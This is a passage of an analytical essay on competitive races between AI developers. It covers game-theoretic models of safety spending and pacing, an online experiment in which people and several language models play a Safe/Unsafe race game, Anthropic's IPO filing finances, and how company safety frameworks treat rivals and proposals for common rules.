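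Full openness slows everyone in Gan's model. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research also speeds up all the others, so it changes the shared danger and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each developer therefore makes the same trade-off between the two that a common rule would set, and the pooled research effort falls to the level under that rule.

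Real openness is much weaker. Developers publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage of being first. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, also read what they publish. Developers can also release an AI model's weights without publishing the research behind it. Partial openness could only shorten leads, which in *Racing to the Precipice* leaves less room for caution.

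More safety work reduces risk less than one might expect because developers respond by racing harder. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75.0% to 53.6%. Safer models make delay less valuable, so developers would raise the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. With 25% of compute used for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but developers would speed up and the risk would end at 66%.

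Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before. The accord could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but only within the limits just described.

That verdict is sound for the model, but it leaves out that the accord's auditors, working inside the companies, could shorten the lag before rivals learn about a secret speed-up. Pacing requires a shorter lag in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. This would work only if the companies agreed on a pace and the auditors' findings reached each company's rivals, and the accord requires neither.

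An agreement to pause can also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose compute keeps growing. As their compute grows, a country that cheats can pass the frozen frontier faster, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In one example, the countries can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. The same problem would affect companies that paused their research but kept buying chips.

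### Whether developers should see each other's progress

Ignorance is safest in *Racing to the Precipice*, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models better information usually makes restraint easier. These results don't contradict each other, because they are about different kinds of information.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each developer chooses only once, so one that learns a rival's strength can only adjust its own safety, and this information can start a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers can see what their rivals do and respond. This lets them enforce restraint, because each knows that racing now would make its rival race later.

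Even information about strength isn't always harmful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the one-shot model so that the stronger competitor doesn't always win. In this model, competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Public knowledge is safer than each competitor knowing only its own strength, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about public knowledge holds only in races of this last kind.

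In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that top AI companies regularly publish their capability results and still invest a lot in safety. They argue this is because success is uncertain enough that a small advantage isn't worth risking an accident. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. Their advice to reveal capabilities applies mainly to the early, uncertain stages of development. If developers came to see a small lead as permanent, the race would become more decisive and the advice might reverse.

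Models also disagree about how much a bigger catastrophe would deter developers, because they differ on whether developers expect their own restraint to change what rivals do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no deterrent effect. Each player in its model assumes that the other will deploy anyway, so the harm from a disaster is the same whether the player deploys or waits, and it doesn't affect the decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, the size of the harm does affect the decision, because a firm that stops can get its rival to stop too, which ends the danger.

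Transparency can still backfire in several situations, including the end of a race, when no one has time left to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verifying research slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side can break out and finish. It proposes an agreement to share the prize, which reduces the reward for finishing first.

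In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news also causes a problem at some levels of mistrust, because it leads each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Monitoring works better in those cases if firms have some reason to trust each other, such as a binding commitment. Keeping capabilities secret doesn't fully solve either problem because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

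*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing test results before a release could reveal coming improvements to competitors, who might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a model has crossed a high threshold, without detailed scores. An evaluator inside a company would face the same trade-off. Rivals need to know whether the company is keeping to the agreed pace, but telling them exactly what its next model can do might give them a reason to race.

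## Race experiments with people and with language models

The models in the last two sections predict what developers would do if each calculated its best response to the others. People often don't calculate this way, but an experiment can test whether they cut corners when a rival does. Elias Fernández Domingos of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and The Anh Han of Teesside University paired strangers online between June 2024 and July 2025 and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. They reported the experiment in July 2026.

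### How the race works

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see each other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players don't know which will be the last. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

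Only the winner risks a "setback", which erases everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Here is a made-up race with a 60% cap:

| Round | Player A | Player B | A's total steps | B's total steps | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
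| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Player B wins by half a step. Three of B's five moves were Unsafe, so the probability of a setback is 3/5 × 60%, or 36%. B has a 64% chance of keeping 108.4 points and otherwise gets nothing, while A is certain to keep 6.6 points.

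Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, whatever the cap. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each with a 10% cap, 27 with a 60% cap and 7 with a 90% cap. So with the two higher caps, the pair does much better by always choosing Safe. But each player is tempted to choose Unsafe once, because a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize against a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race, that move brings only a 10% risk of a setback, even with the 90% cap.

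### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. They registered their hypotheses in advance, including that players would choose Unsafe less often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap. Instead, the rate was slightly higher with the 90% cap (56.4%) than with the 60% cap (55.8%). The data are still consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction.

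They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict how the player raced.

After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with the 10% cap. These players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the others, and the difference was significant in a simple test. However, 69% of this group was South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, sex, age and risk preference. A ninefold change in the maximum risk therefore had no clear effect on how people played.

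### Copying a rival's last move

The more interesting findings come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han had not registered in advance. They used a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move depend on earlier events in the race.

The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. For a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the log-odds of choosing Unsafe were 0.607 higher if the rival had just played Unsafe, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

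The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In the regression Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.282 (about 1.3 times the odds) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like an immediate response may therefore be two players settling into a shared habit. Both models leave most of the variation between rounds unexplained.

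A rival's Safe move also makes a player more likely to play Safe. Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing depend on this kind of response. The experiment modestly supports this assumption, though its players saw each other's choices immediately and companies don't.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population whose members imitate strategies that earn more. With strong imitation, it predicts almost universal Unsafe play with the two lower caps and almost none at 90%, very unlike what people did. It fits the data best when imitation is so weak that someone who sees a strategy earning 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time. Many different models could fit with that much noise, so I don't consider the match strong evidence.

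### Being ahead or behind

Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that fear of falling behind leads people to take risks. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (0.296 in log-odds). The p-value is just under 0.05, and the result is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move.

The effect of a lead also depends on what the two players did in the previous round. The table adds up the published coefficients for each case:

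| Previous round | Change in log-odds of Unsafe per step ahead | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After playing Unsafe, people who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again than people who were behind. The separate totals have no published standard errors, but the difference between the "both Safe" row and the "player Unsafe, rival Safe" row is statistically significant. In a simpler regression where position has the same effect in every case, leaders play Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

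The scoring makes it hard to tell how a player's position affects their choices. Every move is worth at least one step and an Unsafe move adds half a step, so the player in front is always the one who has played Unsafe more often. A one-step lead means two more Unsafe moves than the rival. Leaders are therefore likely to include more people who were already inclined to play Unsafe, which could hide any tendency to play more safely when ahead.

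In the one-shot models, the leader has its advantage from the start, and a larger lead allows more caution. Nobody in this experiment started with a lead, so the experiment can't test that claim.

In older contest experiments, people trailing a rival also took more risk. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012), students staked 68.2 of every 100 units on a risky lottery when behind and 47.2 when ahead. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) found that rankings increased risk-taking among underperforming finance professionals.

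### What the design can't show

Every player in the race had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. The student experiment did include a group without competition. When students saw results after every round, those competing for a prize staked 60 units on average, compared with 49 for those paid only for their own results. When they saw results every three rounds, those competing staked slightly less, 55 compared with 59. The lottery had nothing to do with safety, but the results suggest that the effect of competition can depend on how often rivals see each other's progress.

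The winner also bore all the risk in the race, losing its own earnings after a setback, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is harm to everyone. The experiment therefore leaves out one reason for recklessness in the theoretical models, which is that rivals bear some of the danger. It also leaves out any reluctance people might feel about harming others.

The loser also never faced a setback. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, and with the 90% cap this is a better strategy than trying to win. In a real AI race, a catastrophe would also harm the company that finished second.

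The players were individuals competing for £2 in a session of about 20 minutes. Companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and employees who may object to a decision, and investors who expect growth. The experiment can't show whether these pressures would make a company more or less careful than one person at a computer.

### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that gave the game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two-player races, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

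The models also responded differently to the cap. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
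| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played Safe with the 60% cap. Two identical players earn the most with this pattern, because always playing Unsafe beats always playing Safe only when the cap is below about 13%. The other models didn't come close to this pattern.

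GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its sequences of moves were different. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some of this difference is expected, because the human sample contains 340 people and each model's sample is one system playing 60 times.

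People's moves depended most on what their rival had just done, and so did Claude Sonnet 5's moves. GPT-5-nano's moves depended mainly on its position in the race, and the moves of two Gemini models depended mainly on the cap.

### Whether the models understood the game

A model can make a legal move without following the state of the race. Pham and colleagues checked for this in 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. They didn't run this check on the seven models in the main comparison, so it's unclear how well those models understood the game.

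Wording also changed the models' choices. When Pham and colleagues gave Qwen the same rules in different stories, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. They also added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, measured risk preference made almost no difference. The description acts as an instruction, so its effect doesn't show a model's own attitude to risk.

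### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in three-, four- and five-player races, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more competitors.

These races can't settle the economists' disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point a round with two players, 0 with four, and −0.2 with five. If everyone plays Unsafe, each earns 2 points with two players and 0.8 with five. A difference between group sizes could therefore come from the smaller payoffs rather than the extra rivals.

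With no description of the executive in the prompt, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, a pattern that resembles fear of falling behind. With the boldest descriptions, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the scoring, because a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in front.

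### What the results mean for companies

The experiment with language models is very weak evidence about how AI companies behave. Pham and colleagues write that the game doesn't model frontier developers, and that a Safe or Unsafe move doesn't measure how safe a model is in general. A company doesn't pass its own attitude to competition on to the models it builds, so Gemini's frequent Unsafe moves are no evidence that Google is reckless.

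The language-model results would matter more if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do before a release. The wording of an agent's instructions could then affect the decision more than the size of the risk does. The experiment with people is better evidence about human decision-makers, but its most reliable finding is only that paired players tend to behave alike.

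## What company filings and safety policies say about rivals and money

Unlike the participants in the race experiment, who competed for £2 and answered to nobody, companies answer to investors. In October 2026, Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. American law requires a company going public to publish a prospectus with its finances and its "risk factors", the things that could reduce the value of its shares. Anthropic therefore had to tell investors publicly how competition could hurt it.

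The prospectus is useful for checking a common argument that spending on compute might weaken safety. In this argument, a developer that signs contracts for enormous amounts of compute needs revenue to pay for them. Customers want the newest models, so revenue depends on frequent releases. Each month of extra safety work then costs the developer money it has already promised to its suppliers.

### Commitments and revenue

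By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, as Nolan reports. The draft investors read in September put the total at $518 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). About $70 billion of the larger total is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year, so if revenue stopped growing, the payments due would use up all of it.

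The commitments require growth, but they are less rigid than the total suggests. Starting in 2027, Anthropic can end its compute lease with SpaceX, which owns xAI, with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon lasts until 2036, and it has to pay for the contracts it can't cancel even if it doesn't use the chips. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice next year's bill.

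The table gives Anthropic's results in billions of dollars, from Nolan and from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | 11.6 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17 | −0.57 |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss came partly from a shortage of compute. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice and at much higher prices. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so it does not have to rush out a model to pay its immediate bills.

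If growth slows, Anthropic could later run short of cash and risk defaulting on its financing, because customers pay for what they use while most infrastructure costs are fixed, according to the summary of the filing in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Amodei described this risk to Dwarkesh Patel as that of a company buying compute for a boom that arrives a year late.

### How much revenue depends on new releases

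Anthropic told investors that new models increase usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, a phrase quoted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

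The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show how many customers would have left if Anthropic had released nothing. Customers move to the newest Claude soon after it appears, so any developer that releases a model every couple of months will earn most of its revenue from recent ones.

Falling prices are a better reason to think that old models lose money quickly. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to the research company Morningstar. Discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Many of its customers have no long-term contract, and the five largest supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one would noticeably reduce revenue.

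Some customers still pay a large premium for a better model. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many companies' models, open-weight models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. The premium gives Anthropic a strong reason to stay ahead of cheaper models that trail by a few months.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes this largely to Anthropic's models losing ground to rivals' in practical use, and mentions claims that summer also reduces demand. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. If this is typical of a weak quarter, a developer that falls slightly behind grows more slowly but doesn't quickly lose its customers.

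### The cost of a month's delay

Growth of 47% a quarter is about 14% a month. If a month's delay had pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by a month, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower, a loss equal to about 1.5% of the cash it held. That probably overstates the loss, because existing customers would have kept increasing their use of older models.

*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The fall followed an event at which the company had disclosed some of its finances. Other AI shares were also falling, so slower growth wasn't the only cause. A $500 billion change in value matters much more to a company raising money than $2 billion of revenue. It also matters to staff, since Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock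 options outstanding.

In its prospectus, quoted by TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less restrained rivals. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had just delayed a training run by more than a month, and it also warns that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

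Anthropic also lists as a risk that using AI to speed up its own research may improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Yet Mowshowitz reads automated research as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says the company is asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

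Risk factors are weak evidence of what managers believe, because lawyers include anything a shareholder might later sue over. Anthropic has 93 pages of them and SpaceX's prospectus has 38, but a longer list can reflect more cautious lawyers as well as more danger. The spending figures are more reliable, since auditors check many of them and misstating them is illegal.

Anthropic's structure also limits what impatient shareholders can do. Its founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company formally elects most of the directors, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The directors must weigh the company's public purpose against profit, and Anthropic warns that this may lower the value of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says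 Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The pressure to release therefore comes mainly from the need to raise money and keep staff, rather than from shareholder votes.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and has postponed the listing until 2027. Until then, outsiders can compare the two companies' spending only through press reports and estimates, and OpenAI has no public list of risk factors about safety or delay.

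### Rivals in the safety frameworks

AI developers have a financial reason to cut safety work short, and safety frameworks are supposed to prevent that. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the protections each level needed. The levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

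Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions for what rivals did. The 2023 version of its safety policy let the company loosen the promise substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a lasting global catastrophe. The October 2024 version had a broader exception, which any competitor could trigger. Anthropic removed the promise entirely in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

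In its place, according to TIME magazine, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The table compares these conditions with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | What rivals have to do | What the developer may then do | Limits on this |
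|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its own required safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be level with Anthropic or ahead of it | Continue without a promise to delay | Match or exceed rivals' safety efforts |
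| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to severe risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protections | Not adopt some protections itself | None specified |

Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless every developer uses them. If one company secures its model weights and another with an equally dangerous model doesn't, a thief can steal the second company's. Google DeepMind therefore presents these protections in its framework as recommendations to the whole industry.

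OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. They depend on whether its own adjustment adds much to a danger that already exists. That is a reasonable test for one company, but every company can apply it. If five developers each decide that their own contribution is small, the total can still be large without any of them breaking its own rules.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI has never applied this clause, and it can easily decide that a rival isn't careful enough to qualify.

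### What the change at Anthropic means

Anthropic defended dropping the pause by arguing that if careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026). In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation (reported in Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

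Gan's model gives some reason to doubt this argument, because restraint by one of its three developers lowers the risk of catastrophe even when the other two keep racing. But the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do useful safety research on the best models. Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how much of that research it could still do after falling behind.

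If Anthropic's managers had judged leadership by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leadership condition in its new promise to delay would not have been met on any day between the policy's start in February and June 2026. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's caution is also proportional to its lead, so the policy resembles what the model predicts a developer would do without one.

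In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added a roadmap for safety work, regular reports on the risks of its models and reviews by outsiders. These additions don't oblige Anthropic to slow down, but they would make it easier for rivals and governments to see what it is doing, which is a condition for developers to slow down together in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. An earlier dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released a third-level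 model in May 2025 without the detailed definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that it had published its changes.

Anthropic also revises the policy often. It published four versions in the 20 months to May 2025, and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4. Some revisions may be small corrections, but a company that can change its own rules every few weeks can't give its rivals much assurance about how it will behave next year.

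On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. As trading began, Amodei said Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development.

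The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening its safety policy. Companies seldom give that reason publicly. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has trained or released a model that the old policy would have blocked.

### How much developers spend on safety

Anthropic describes its safety work as "resource-intensive" and says it has to divide limited funds between compute, expensive staff and safety, but its prospectus doesn't give the amount it spends on safety. The closest figure comes from a September 2026 disclosure that safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni.

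If safety took 6% of the $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, it received about $350 million. That would be 4% of all Anthropic's compute spending, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. The $350 million and 4% figures are rough because the 6% comes from one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety.

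Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all of that cost as safety spending, or none of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models in use adds 20% to the compute for the inference being monitored, but a figure for research spending would leave out this safety cost. A developer could also report a high safety share because its research budget is small.

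OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Because the promise covered a fixed amount of compute, the team's share of OpenAI's growing total would have shrunk every year even if OpenAI had kept its word.

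No two frontier developers publish their safety staff, compute or budgets on the same basis, so readers cannot tell from disclosures whether Anthropic spends more on safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whether any of them spends less when a rival gets close. Comparing each company's safety spending before and after a rival gets close would be the most direct test of whether competition reduces safety work, and it would need several years of figures.

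The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts uses published documents and a questionnaire to grade companies on topics such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five others, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, a D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or surpasses people.

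These grades reward published policies, so a company that works carefully in private will score badly, while one that publishes a good policy and ignores it can score well. The Index also can't show the effect of competition, because its graders compare companies with each other and with an ideal, not with what the same company would do without rivals. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic even though his organisation's Index had ranked the company first. The two judgments are compatible, since the highest grade was only a C+.

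### How competition could help safety

Anthropic's founders believe that a careful company at the frontier can improve the whole industry. According to Wang and Soni, the company told investors that making AI safe and trustworthy is a shared duty and that "the market will reward it". Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

Business customers have reasons to pay for safety. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its systems wants one that won't leak data or exceed its instructions. More than half of the 500 largest American companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. This fits Amodei's claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Claude is good at writing code. Nothing in the filings shows which explanation is right, and Anthropic itself calls the returns on its safety spending unclear.

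Reputation is a weaker incentive for safety because AI companies share it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. A developer that prevents an accident therefore benefits its competitors too. Shared reputation also gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, which helps explain why rivals might support common rules.

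The strongest evidence for the optimistic view concerns developers setting an example. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, other leading developers wrote their own. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that legislators then drew on these frameworks for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A developer can only set an example if others pay attention, and they probably pay more attention to one near the frontier.

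A leader can also lower standards by example. If Anthropic had to drop its pause because rivals were moving too fast, those rivals can now cite its decision to justify weakening their own commitments. Laws only partly limit the damage. SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

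Conditional promises could either preserve safeguards or weaken them. People in the race experiment tended to copy a rival's last move, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written a version of this into their policies. Each company has a reason to keep strict safeguards if they all start with them and can verify each other's. But if one relaxes its safeguards, or the others wrongly believe it has, the rest can follow without breaking a promise. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has actually relaxed its safeguards, so a common rule with inspections would be more dependable than separate conditional promises.

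### Proposals for common rules

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't demand an immediate pause. The letter shows that many people inside the companies don't trust competition to set a safe speed, though the signatories chose to sign and may not be typical of their colleagues.

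Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will accept the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does. That position is consistent with what Amodei said at Davos in January, and is what Fudenberg and Koh's September model predicts for firms in the range where either racing or pacing can last.

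In November Amodei set out what a law could require of frontier developers:

- risk assessments and tests by outsiders, with evaluators working inside each company
- government power to block a training run that looks too dangerous
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would also apply to rivals, targets the feedback loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The difference suggests that the company thinks it can wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

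An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which have trailed American ones by seven months on average. A 90-day wait would use up less than half of that lead, or three quarters of the narrowest gap, four months. If each new generation of models triggered another wait, the delays would add up. This is one reason the employees call for an international effort in their letter.

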